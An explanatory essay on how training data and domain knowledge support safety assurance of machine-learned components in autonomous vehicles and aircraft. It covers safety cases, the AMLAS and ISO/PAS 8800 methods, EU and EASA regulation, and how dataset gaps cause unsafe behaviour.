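# Reliable data and domain knowledge as requirements for safe AI in autonomous systems

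## Autonomous systems, learned components and the case for their safety

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a human deciding each action. Examples include driverless trains, drones, uncrewed ships, factory robots and self-driving cars, but their makers differ greatly in how much they know beforehand about what the machine will encounter. London's Docklands Light Railway is an early autonomous system, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the trains. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reports that railways of this kind have good safety records.

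A car on a public road must handle conditions that its developers cannot control. Children run out between parked vehicles, and snow covers the lane markings. Nobody has managed to write rules that let a computer recognise a pedestrian in every coat, posture and light. Developers instead collect many examples and have the software derive its behaviour from them. A part of the system built this way, such as a pedestrian detector, is called a learned component.

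The examples used to train a learned component serve much of the purpose that a written specification serves in ordinary engineering. If they contain mistakes or leave out some operating condition, the component may behave unsafely in use. Because developers also test the component on examples, the evidence that the system is safe can contain the same defect without anyone noticing.

### From camera to brakes

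McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating four steps: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a car that has to obey stop signs, which makes it easier to see what passes from one step to the next.

Sensing begins with a video camera. One high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, a little over six million numbers. Pre-processing software evens out the light, removes noise and shrinks the image. The object detector, the learned component in this chain, then puts a box round each object in the frame and assigns the object a class, such as "car" or "stop sign". An object database combines the detector's output with that of other sensors, tracks each object and estimates its path. The database has finite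 room, so the software must merge or discard entries. The decision component reads the database and selects an action, and control electronics carry it out through the brakes, accelerator and steering.

Suppose the detector fails to draw a box around a stop sign. The sign never enters the database, so the decision component issues no command to slow down and the car drives into the junction at speed, even though every component after the detector has worked as designed.

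A car can still respond to a road sign that its detector misses in one frame. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so a camera taking 30 frames a second records the sign about 130 times over the last 60 metres. The decision component needs the sign to be detected in only some of those frames, provided they come early enough. The greater danger is a run of misses with the same cause. Fog or an overhanging branch that hides a sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next, and a detector trained without examples of signs in fog may miss the sign for the entire approach. If misses were independent, a detector that failed on one frame in ten would almost never fail on all of them.

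Paterson and colleagues list other errors that can do harm. A car staying on a motorway may brake hard for a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving it. A detector may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, or mistake a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign. A car that stops without reason risks being hit from behind, so developers cannot make it safe by having the detector report a sign on the slightest evidence. The severity of each error depends on the road, the speed and the rest of the vehicle. Safety engineers assess it through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system could cause harm.

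### How a component learns

Most detectors come from supervised learning. Each example is a pair: an input xᵢ, such as an image, and a label yᵢ, the answer that training and testing treat as true, such as a box marked "stop sign". Some unknown function f links images to right answers, and the aim is to find a function h that approximates it. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output of h lies from the label. Training adjusts the numerical parameters of h, often millions of them, so as to make the average loss over the n examples small:

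average loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The choice of loss function ℓ is a safety decision, because a loss that weights all errors equally penalizes mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign no more than mistaking one warning sign for another.

Low loss on the training examples proves little by itself. A program that stored every training image with its label would score perfectly on those images but fail on new ones. Developers want generalisation, meaning good performance on cases the component has not met, and they can measure it only on examples not used in training. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introduction from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper along with the answers. The test examples must still match what the component was trained to do, just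 as an exam must match the course.

Developers therefore keep training, internal test and verification data separate. The component learns its behaviour from the training data, part of which teams usually hold back for tuning. Internal test data let the team compare candidate models and decide whether to develop them further. Each comparison makes the test slightly less reliable, because a team that tries fifty models and keeps the best scorer will have chosen it partly because it happened to suit those particular images. Developers have no access to the verification data until they judge a model fit for release, when the data are used to check the finished component against its safety requirements. In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a separate verification team also writes its own requirements for the data it collects. This is a sensible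 precaution, since a team that reused the developers' list of road conditions would miss any conditions the list left out.

### When examples replace the specification

Assurance means giving justified confidence, by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers assure ordinary software largely by tracing. They start from a statement of what the system should do, break it into more exact requirements, and link each requirement to a part of the design and to lines of code. For emergency braking, one requirement might be to apply full brakes if an object lies in the vehicle's path and the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A reviewer can find the lines that implement this requirement, and a tester can try 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. If a test fails, engineers can follow the trace back to the lines at fault.

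A learned detector has no such trace. Engineers can specify how well it must perform, for example what share of stop signs it must find, but they cannot define a stop sign in terms of six million pixel values. The training examples stand in for that definition, and Dstl says they capture many of the requirements only imprecisely. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2019) call the lack of a complete specification of what the system should do a "semantic gap".

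A specification made of examples is always incomplete. The National Academies point out that nobody can collect every combination of camera image and reading from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. Safety between the examples therefore depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their labels. Some learning methods have difficulty meeting this smoothness assumption. A failed test also does not identify a faulty line of code, so engineers may have to add data, retrain the component and test all of it again. Mathematical proof can help with narrow properties, such as showing that very small changes to an image will not alter its class, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore still relies on testing, which depends on data.

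McDermid and colleagues hold that the principles of older safety engineering still apply, including the search for single points of failure, but that its methods need supplements. The safety engineer Simon Burton, who leads work on an international standard for AI in road vehicles, takes a similar view in the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024). Burton acknowledges that these technologies are often hard to analyse as rigorously as engineers have analysed safety-critical software, but he thinks there is a way to introduce them gradually.

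### The safety case and its vocabulary

The usual way to justify an autonomous system's safety is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Its top claim might be that a car's object detector meets its safety requirements on British roads. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the training images resemble what the car's camera will record and that the labels are correct, and each of these is backed by a document or a test result. The nuclear industry, makers of medical devices and air traffic control already use safety cases, and Paterson and colleagues have developed a method, AMLAS, for building one for a learned component. The argument holds only for the setting it names, so the case for British roads would not cover German ones. Dstl adds that a sound case also includes evidence against the system.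 If a team has found no such evidence, it probably has not searched thoroughly enough.

Regulators have taken up the approach for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous cars, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring performance after deployment. The rules follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises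 the draft version, which specified that a safety case involves claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

Claims about data need terms exact enough for a reviewer to check them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which the system has to work | Motorways only, by day, in good weather |
| Data requirement | A checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or how accurate it must be | Every box must enclose the whole stop sign, even where a branch hides part of it |
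| Coverage (in many standards, "completeness") | The extent to which the relevant conditions and their combinations occur in a dataset | Images of rainy days and dry nights leave a gap at rainy nights |
| Representativeness | The extent to which a dataset matches the conditions of use, including how often each occurs | A dataset that is half snow scenes does not represent a city with five days of snow a year |
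| Distribution shift | A difference between the conditions in the data and those met in use | A scan reader trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital for military veterans |
| Domain knowledge | What people who work in the field of use know about its conditions, rules, hazards and exceptions | Rural drivers expect livestock on the road |
| Runtime monitor | A check, running during operation, that signals when the system may be outside the conditions its makers built it for | A check on position and daylight signals when a daytime motorway system meets dusk or an exit road |

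Coverage and representativeness can conflict. A representative sample of a year's driving may include only a handful of foggy junctions, while a set with equal numbers of clear and foggy junctions covers fog far better but gives a false picture of how often it occurs. The choice depends on how the team will use the data. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain more than a natural share of difficult but realistic cases, whereas estimating how often a car will fail in a year requires the natural proportions, or a correction for the difference.

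### Two claims about data and knowledge

One claim is that engineers can assure a learned component only as far as they can assure its data. The data serve as both the specification it learns from and the test it has to pass. If a detector's training and test images come from the same sunny city, it may score very well on a test that doesn't measure how it performs in snow. A larger network might cope with snow, but engineers would still have no evidence that it did.

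The main doubt is whether safeguards elsewhere in the system can make up for poor data. A radar may detect what the camera misses, or a runtime monitor may stop the vehicle. Dstl accepts that high confidence in a conventionally programmed monitor can reduce the confidence needed in the learned component. The National Academies likewise treat a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

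However, safeguards also have weaknesses. A monitor that relies on a learned component to recognise fog will sometimes miss it, and two detectors trained on the same images may miss the same things. Stopping is not always safe either, especially on a level crossing. A safeguard does not change the claim about the detector, because it adds no knowledge of the detector itself. It can reduce how much people need to know about the detector, but evidence is needed to establish by how much.

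The other claim is that deciding what the data must contain takes knowledge that the data do not supply. If a collection of road images includes no level crossings, someone who knows the roads has to notice the omission. Paterson and colleagues therefore have domain experts set the range of conditions, such as rain, fog and glare, in which a detector must work, and consult them on combinations that human drivers find especially hard. Image counts also do not measure the consequences of an error. They may show that cattle on the road are rare, but not what happens when a car hits one at 100 km/h.

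Enough data might make expert knowledge unnecessary, but that depends on whether dangerous conditions appear in the data often enough to learn from, and on whether anyone can tell when they don't. Accuracy tends to rise with the amount of training data along a regular curve, often a scaling law, which designers can use to estimate how many examples they need to reach a given target. A fleet that records millions of kilometres may also encounter conditions that no expert would have thought to list. But designers fit the curve to the data they have, so it doesn't reflect conditions that never occur in that data. Developers currently respond by training on data as diverse as possible, which the National Academies consider helpful but no guarantee that every important kind of variation will appear.

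## Turning hazards and operating conditions into data requirements

Knowledge of the roads helps a data team only once someone has written it down as statements a reviewer can check. "Collect images in bad weather" doesn't specify anything a reviewer can count. With AMLAS, the safety-case method of Paterson and colleagues, a team starts from a hazard, derives a requirement on the component, restates it as a requirement on the trained model, and ends with checkable requirements on the data. The worked example is again the stop-sign detector. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from a real car, but it is detailed enough to show what evidence each step needs.

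### From the hazard to the detector

The hazard is that a car drives past a stop sign and hits another vehicle in the junction. Safety engineers first set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Suppose they accept one miss in 100,000 miles and expect 20 signs per 1,000 miles. The car then meets 2,000 signs in 100,000 miles, so it may miss one sign in 2,000.

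The detector may miss some frames, but the car has to recognise the sign early enough to stop without harsh braking, even at its highest speed on a slippery road. From these considerations Paterson and colleagues derive three safety requirements for the detector:

- SR1: it must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
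- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80-metre limit assumes that the car travels slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 93 metres from 80 km/h. SR1 would therefore be too weak for a fast rural road, and anyone who later adds such roads to the operational design domain (ODD) has to revisit it.

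What the 95% figure means depends on how testers count. Scattered misses do no harm, but if testers pool the frames from 1,000 signs, a detector can also reach 95% by finding 950 of the signs in all their frames and never finding the other 50. It would then miss one sign in 20, a hundred times the rate in the calculation above. The words "any stop sign" suggest that the limit applies to each sign separately, so the test has to measure it that way.

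SR2 relies heavily on the decision component to filter out false detections. At 30 frames a second, a detector just inside the 1% limit could report a phantom stop sign about 18 times a minute. If the decision component waits for three such reports in a row, and the errors are independent, the car will brake for a phantom only about once in nine hours. But a red advertising board that looks like a stop sign will fool the detector in frame after frame, so the team also needs images of such boards in its data.

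Teams in other fields have struggled with these early steps too. Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians had to work with developers and safety engineers to define which treatments would be unsafe. This step was simpler for a wildfire alert system, whose safety case centres on two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm.

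### From the detector to the trained model

Engineers next restate the requirements in terms of something they can measure on a model's output. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision (mAP), a common score for object detectors. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. Each box comes with a confidence score, and a team that accepts boxes with lower confidence will usually find more signs at the price of more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

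average precision = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The mAP is the mean of this figure over all object classes. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The model requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs.

An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee SR1. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, and they compare missed signs and false alarms directly when choosing between candidate models. Those measurements support the safety claim better than average precision does.

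Location is harder still, because IoU measures overlap in the image and SR3 is stated in metres. A 1,920-pixel-wide camera image with a 60-degree field of view shows a 75-centimetre-wide stop sign as about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the software estimates distance from the size of the box, a 17-pixel-wide box puts the sign nearly 5 metres too close, although the IoU of the two boxes is almost 0.9. Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that a box whose IoU is too low for the mAP requirement also breaks the distance limit. But the safety case needs the converse, that any box that breaks the distance limit counts as an error in the mAP. The 17-pixel box breaks the limit but would count as correct under most overlap thresholds.

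To check that model requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements, engineers usually either have domain experts review them or simulate a car whose detector performs exactly as required and see whether the car stops. The simulation could expose the problem with MLR1, because a simulated detector can have an mAP of 0.90 and still miss one sign in ten.

### From operating conditions to data

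A further requirement, MLR2, demands the same score across a list of operating conditions.

| Feature | Values in the example |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare (angle in degrees) | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The safety case must also justify this choice of features, and the list has gaps. It omits snow, which does fall on British roads, and its range excludes a sign that is 70% hidden by a hedge. "Medium" rain needs a definition, perhaps in millimetres per hour, so that two people would sort the same images in the same way. The most surprising omission is distance. SR1 applies from 80 metres, where the sign is about 16 pixels wide, but a dataset of close-ups could include every value in the table.

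Paterson and colleagues then set data requirements for four properties. Relevance is how closely the data match the environment and equipment of the finished system. Completeness, or coverage, is whether the listed conditions occur in the samples of every class. Accuracy concerns errors and variation in collecting, processing and labelling the data, and balance concerns the number of samples in each class. The example has five data requirements, and its team offers evidence for each.

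| Data requirement | Property | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | Relevance | Another camera took them, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2: all signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany; staff check them and remove those with irrelevant signs |
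| DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it | Accuracy | Labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: every road sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of samples | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples exist for each viable combination of the six features | Completeness | Heavy rain was scarce, so the team added synthetic images |

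The camera evidence for DR1 is limited. Two cameras with the same resolution can differ in how they handle a low sun, how much noise they produce in the dark and how they render red. They may also be mounted at different heights and behind different windscreens. The team could mount both cameras on one car, drive through the conditions in the feature table and compare the detector's results on the paired images. If glare hides more signs in the new camera's images, the old images are not a fair substitute for glare conditions, regardless of the average performance listed in the data sheets.

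Removing foreign signs from the German images satisfies the wording of DR2 but does not add the British conditions that the images lack. Cars in Britain drive on the left, so signs and oncoming traffic appear in different parts of the image, and British give-way signs carry words that German ones lack. The team would need to list the UK signs, count the usable images of each, and then test the detector on images from British roads, preferably from several regions. A drop in performance on the British images would show that the detector had learned features of German streets along with the signs.

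Synthetic images of heavy rain need to resemble real ones in the respects that affect the detector. Artificial streaks on a clear image may leave out drops on the lens, spray from lorries and reflections on wet tarmac. The team therefore needs some real images of heavy rain that are not used in training. It can train one detector with the synthetic images and one without, then compare both on the real ones. Adding images of heavy rain also doesn't ensure that the dataset meets DR5 as written, because the reported shortage concerns a single feature and DR5 covers combinations of features. The table allows 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. DR5 also sets no minimum number of images per combination, so one image of each would meet the requirement.

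The evidence for the other two requirements has smaller gaps. For DR3, the example describes how labellers learned to mark partly hidden vehicles, although the requirement is about stop signs. It also omits the size of the random sample and the share of wrong boxes. For DR4, the merged class means that the detector can no longer distinguish a warning about deer from one about cattle. That is acceptable if the car should respond to both in the same way, which the hazard analysis should establish. Equal numbers are also a weak target, since ten images of each sign would meet it. The general definition of balance in AMLAS is better because it requires enough samples of each class to meet the safety requirements.

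Teams can correct such weaknesses as they go, because AMLAS allows them to reopen an earlier stage in response to later results. In an illustrative test, the detector's mAP falls below 0.90 once simulated fog passes 0.5 on a severity scale. If fog on the roads gets thicker than that, the team has to collect more foggy images or change the requirement. Someone must first work out how many metres of visibility 0.5 corresponds to. The open questions listed by Paterson and colleagues include how to justify data properties from a safety perspective and how to define precise safety metrics.

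### A lifecycle and nine properties for datasets

The automotive counterpart to this method is ISO/PAS 8800, the International Organization for Standardization's 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, applies it to datasets and treats data much as engineers treat safety-critical code. A team develops requirements for the dataset, designs it, and implements it by collecting and labelling the data. The team then checks whether the dataset meets its specification (verification) and suits its intended use (validation). After deployment, the team maintains the dataset as roads, vehicles and the model change.

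ISO/PAS 8800 names nine properties from which teams derive further requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the kind of evidence that supports each. The right-hand column applies their description to the stop-sign detector.

| Property | Supporting evidence | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling instructions, quality checks or a measured rate of label errors | Share of boxes that cut off part of a sign |
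| Completeness | Explicit targets for coverage, or checks for missing metadata | Number of images of dark, rainy junctions |
| Correctness | Evidence that data correspond to the real phenomenon | Colours of signs as the camera records them |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data, and a search for overlaps | No junction appears in both training and test images |
| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors | Labels still match their images after compression |
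| Representativeness | Comparison of the data's distribution with the ODD | Share of rural junctions in the data and on the routes |
| Temporality | A policy for ageing, drift and updates | New images after a change in sign design |
| Traceability | Records from which others can reconstruct how the team used the data | The version of the dataset behind each model |
| Verifiability | Objective procedures that a machine can repeat | A script that counts images by condition |

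The list is longer than the four properties in AMLAS mainly because it groups record-keeping and the passage of time with content. AMLAS covers independence separately, by keeping the verification data from the developers. Independence is easy to violate by accident. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a team that randomly assigns frames to training and test sets will test the detector on near-copies of its training images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe an analysis of two public datasets for online mapping, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets often cover the same places. When researchers split the data by location, the performance of mapping methods dropped significantly.

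Abbaspour and colleagues apply four established methods of safety analysis to the dataset to find requirements that a list of properties would not suggest. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" with each part of the data. For stop signs, "no" might point to missing night images and "wrong" to boxes around the wrong sign. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and traces it back to possible causes, such as a lack of examples. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a fault, such as a labelling error, and traces how it could affect the car. System-theoretic process analysis identifies unsafe control actions that arise from interactions between parts, such as a car failing to brake because road conditions have come to differ from those in the training data.

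HAZOP and system-theoretic analysis depend on the people who carry them out, as Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge. A guide word prompts a question about night driving, but someone still has to know that the local buses run on unlit roads. A fault tree starts from an identified hazard, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### Passing a check and choosing the right threshold

Abbaspour and colleagues also show how a team might verify individual requirements. One requirement is that the real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames. Another is that there must be at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validating a model that assigns each pixel to a class. Their test cases for this second requirement include a set of 11,000 labelled images, which passes, and one of 9,000, which fails. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled also fails, which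 is useful in practice because it catches 1,500 images that the labelling process missed.

None of these cases tests whether 10,000 is the right number. A camera taking 30 frames a second records 10,000 images in under six minutes, so labelled footage from a single drive down a sunny street would meet the requirement. In the case study, reviewers trace the requirement back to the AI system's requirements to ensure that the volume is statistically adequate for the ODD, but the study includes no calculation that derives 10,000 from the ODD. The calculation would need a list of the conditions to cover, the car's acceptable error rate and the team's desired confidence level, and it would probably produce a separate figure for each condition.

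The same problem is more acute in a requirement that limits the samples to pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. In the test cases, samples at 69.9% and 70.0% pass, while those at 70.1% and 70.2% fail. A sample at 70.0% also fails if the labeller measured it incorrectly. These tests confirm that the software applies the limit, but they require a precision that labellers can hardly achieve, because labellers must guess the outline of the part of a person they cannot see.

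The limit itself may exclude the pedestrians the car most needs to detect. A pedestrian half a metre wide, walking at 1.5 metres per second, takes a third of a second to come out fully from behind a parked van. A car at 50 km/h covers about 4.6 metres in that time. The car's speed, its brakes and the width of the street determine whether the detector has to react to a head and one leg or can wait for the whole body. A team could use these factors to calculate the degree of occlusion at which detection must begin, and then require a minimum number of samples on both sides of it. As written, the requirement sets only a maximum, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would satisfy it.

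One of the methods that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, "error guessing", goes beyond the written requirements. Engineers use their experience of similar systems to look for failures that no specification mentions and that a counting script would miss. For example, if a vision system might mistake shadows for obstacles, the team collects real images of such shadows, creates synthetic ones and adds both to the tests.

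Public driving datasets provide little guidance on thresholds. Abbaspour and colleagues examined the published documentation of the widely used KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open datasets. All three have explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. The evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness is only partial, because the publications describe the data as diverse or of high quality without stating coverage targets or measured label error rates. These ratings concern the documentation, so a dataset may be better than its rating, but a company that reuses one in a safety case would have to supply the missing evidence itself.

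### What practitioners found missing

Engineers had described these difficulties before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked on machine learning for critical systems for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight came from five companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academic researchers with experience in industry. The interviews yielded 17 challenges in six groups, including eight challenges about training data.

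Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements on data variety or criteria for completeness were missing. A developer of sensor and perception systems recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. A test engineer wanted to know how much of the data should come from darkness, rain and snow. A researcher in functional safety asked whether a good measure of variety existed. Even a requirement that images contain a road left people unsure what kind of road was meant. Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines, which arose partly because companies chose data by habits that had developed over time without proper documentation.

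Heyn and colleagues also found that the operational design domain (ODD) can depend on the data available, although the data should be chosen to fit the ODD. A company that has only daytime images can legitimately restrict its car to daytime, and its claim of coverage will then be true if something actually stops the car from driving at dusk. But a company that describes the ODD only in the terms its dataset records may miss relevant conditions. If the metadata have a field for rain but none for low sun, the ODD may omit low sun, and the dataset will then look complete because the ODD was based on it.

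Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used had no suitable guidance for machine learning. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, helps engineers set acceptable failure rates for hardware, but for software it focuses on the development process. The study shows that experienced people at established firms were asking for basic definitions, but with ten interviewees, some of whom the companies nominated, it cannot show how common each complaint was.

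Later standards address part of this problem. ISO/PAS 8800 provides a list of properties and a lifecycle, and recommends carrying out safety analysis on the data. A team now has a procedure for answering the test engineer's question about darkness and snow. It consults the ODD and the hazard analysis, sets a target and records its reasons, but it still has to decide what the target should be. Abbaspour and colleagues list imprecise safety requirements and the difficulty of validating the completeness of large datasets among the remaining challenges.

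There is still no agreed measure of variety either. In aviation, a two-year research project called MLEAP, whose report the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published, produced a grid for choosing among methods of assessing completeness and representativeness. Developers now have a choice of methods, which the interviewees lacked in 2023, but they must still explain why one method suits a given aircraft or car.

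### What law and regulators demand

Europe's most general legal requirement for data is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical setting where the system will be used, so a developer would need to justify using German images for a system meant for Ireland, where traffic drives on the left. Another clause, which EASA quotes in slides on its own draft rules, requires developers to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety. Article 10 does not specify how many images are needed or how to measure completeness.

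Article 10 does not apply directly to most autonomous vehicles and aircraft. Motor vehicles, aircraft, railways and marine equipment already have their own EU safety laws, and the Act lists them in Section B of its Annex I. Under the amended text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 10 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, into account when it writes rules under each sector's law. Article 10 will therefore apply to carmakers only in the form that future vehicle rules give it. In the meantime, a carmaker's claims about data belong in the safety case that the United Nations rules of June 2026 call for.

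The same amendment moved machinery, which includes many factory robots, from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules start on the same date for products still in Section A, and on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III. The European Union had originally set August 2026 as the general date, but it postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. Developers would look to those standards for the meaning of "sufficiently representative".

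Aviation has gone furthest in turning the Act into sector-specific rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 10. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation ran for three months and that EASA invited makers of both crewed and uncrewed aircraft to take part. In June EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. Earlier versions covered systems that assist or cooperate with people. The new draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

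In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says developers should control how they collect, select and label data, and manage its quality and representativeness within the system's declared operational domain. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. The amount of evidence should rise with the safety risk and with how much people rely on the system. These questions are meant for an early discussion with an applicant and contain no thresholds.

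Data requirements depend on a good description of the operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that in EASA's framework each learned component has its own operational design domain (ODD), which must also guide how its data is selected, collected and prepared. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, developers had no further guidance on how to define that ODD or the wider operational domain of the whole system, and the work proposes its own method.

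## How gaps in training data lead to unsafe behaviour

Training adjusts a learned component to lower its average loss over all the training examples, with no separate goals for rain, darkness or rural roads. That average can be low even if the component fails completely in a condition it will meet on the road.

### Why a rare condition barely counts

A team can split the average loss by condition. If condition i makes up a share pᵢ of the examples, and the average loss on those examples is Lᵢ, then

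average loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 images show heavy rain, and a detector gets 9,900 of the other 9,980 right. Its accuracy is 99.2% if it also gets every rainy image right and 99.0% if it gets them all wrong, so complete failure in heavy rain lowers its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. An adjustment that fixed all 20 rainy images but caused 30 new errors in clear weather would lower the accuracy, even if the new errors were harmless and the rainy images showed stop signs at a busy junction. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which larger groups have more influence on the average error, so a model that minimises this average does well overall but poorly on minority groups.

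Classifiers are usually trained to minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the right answer, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than accuracy does. If the detector gives the right answer a probability of 1% on every rainy image and 99% on all the others, the 20 rainy images account for nearly half of the total loss, and training will reduce their loss. But a network with millions of parameters can do this by memorising details of the 20 images, such as a particular puddle or lorry, without learning how rain changes the look of a stop sign.

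Teams can also train a model to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes this method, called group distributionally robust optimisation. In its basic form, it requires someone to sort the examples into groups first, so it helps only with conditions that people have thought of. It also adds no information, because 20 rainy images that count 500 times each still show only 20 scenes.

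### Four kinds of gap

Rarity is one of four faults that a dataset can have, and a count of the images reveals only some of them.

| Gap | Stop-sign example | Does counting images reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition absent | No image shows snow | Only if someone has listed snow |
| Condition too rare | 20 images in 10,000 show heavy rain | Yes, if the records include rainfall |
| Misleading correlation | Nearly every stop sign has a white line on the road beside it | Only if someone counts signs with and without the line |
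| Condition changed after collection | The authorities introduce a new sign design | No, because the count describes the old roads |

When a condition is absent from the training data, its share pᵢ is zero and its loss drops out of the sum, so training does not directly constrain what the component does in that condition. If the data contain no snowy streets, for example, the component will still produce an output for one. That output may be right, but only to the extent that snowy streets resemble something in the data.

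A misleading correlation can do harm even when every class has plenty of examples. Models often rely on shortcut features, which *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes as predictive on average but not causally related to the label. In a standard example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier learns to rely on the water and performs poorly on waterbirds on land.

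Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, produced such a shortcut deliberately. They made four versions of a dataset of bus and truck images, raising the share of white trucks from 75% to 90%. Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias, but the detector's mean average precision (mAP) for trucks fell by 21% on the original test images. A team that tested only on the biased images would have concluded that the detector had improved.

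A proof in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows why more data of the same kind does not help. The proof assumes two groups of examples and a misleading feature that always agrees with the label in the larger group and always contradicts it in the smaller one. If the larger group makes up a share ρ of the data, the correlation between feature and label is 2ρ − 1, or 0.8 when ρ is 90%. For a model that minimises the average loss, collecting more of the common cases raises ρ, which cannot reduce the smaller group's loss minus the larger group's and may increase it.

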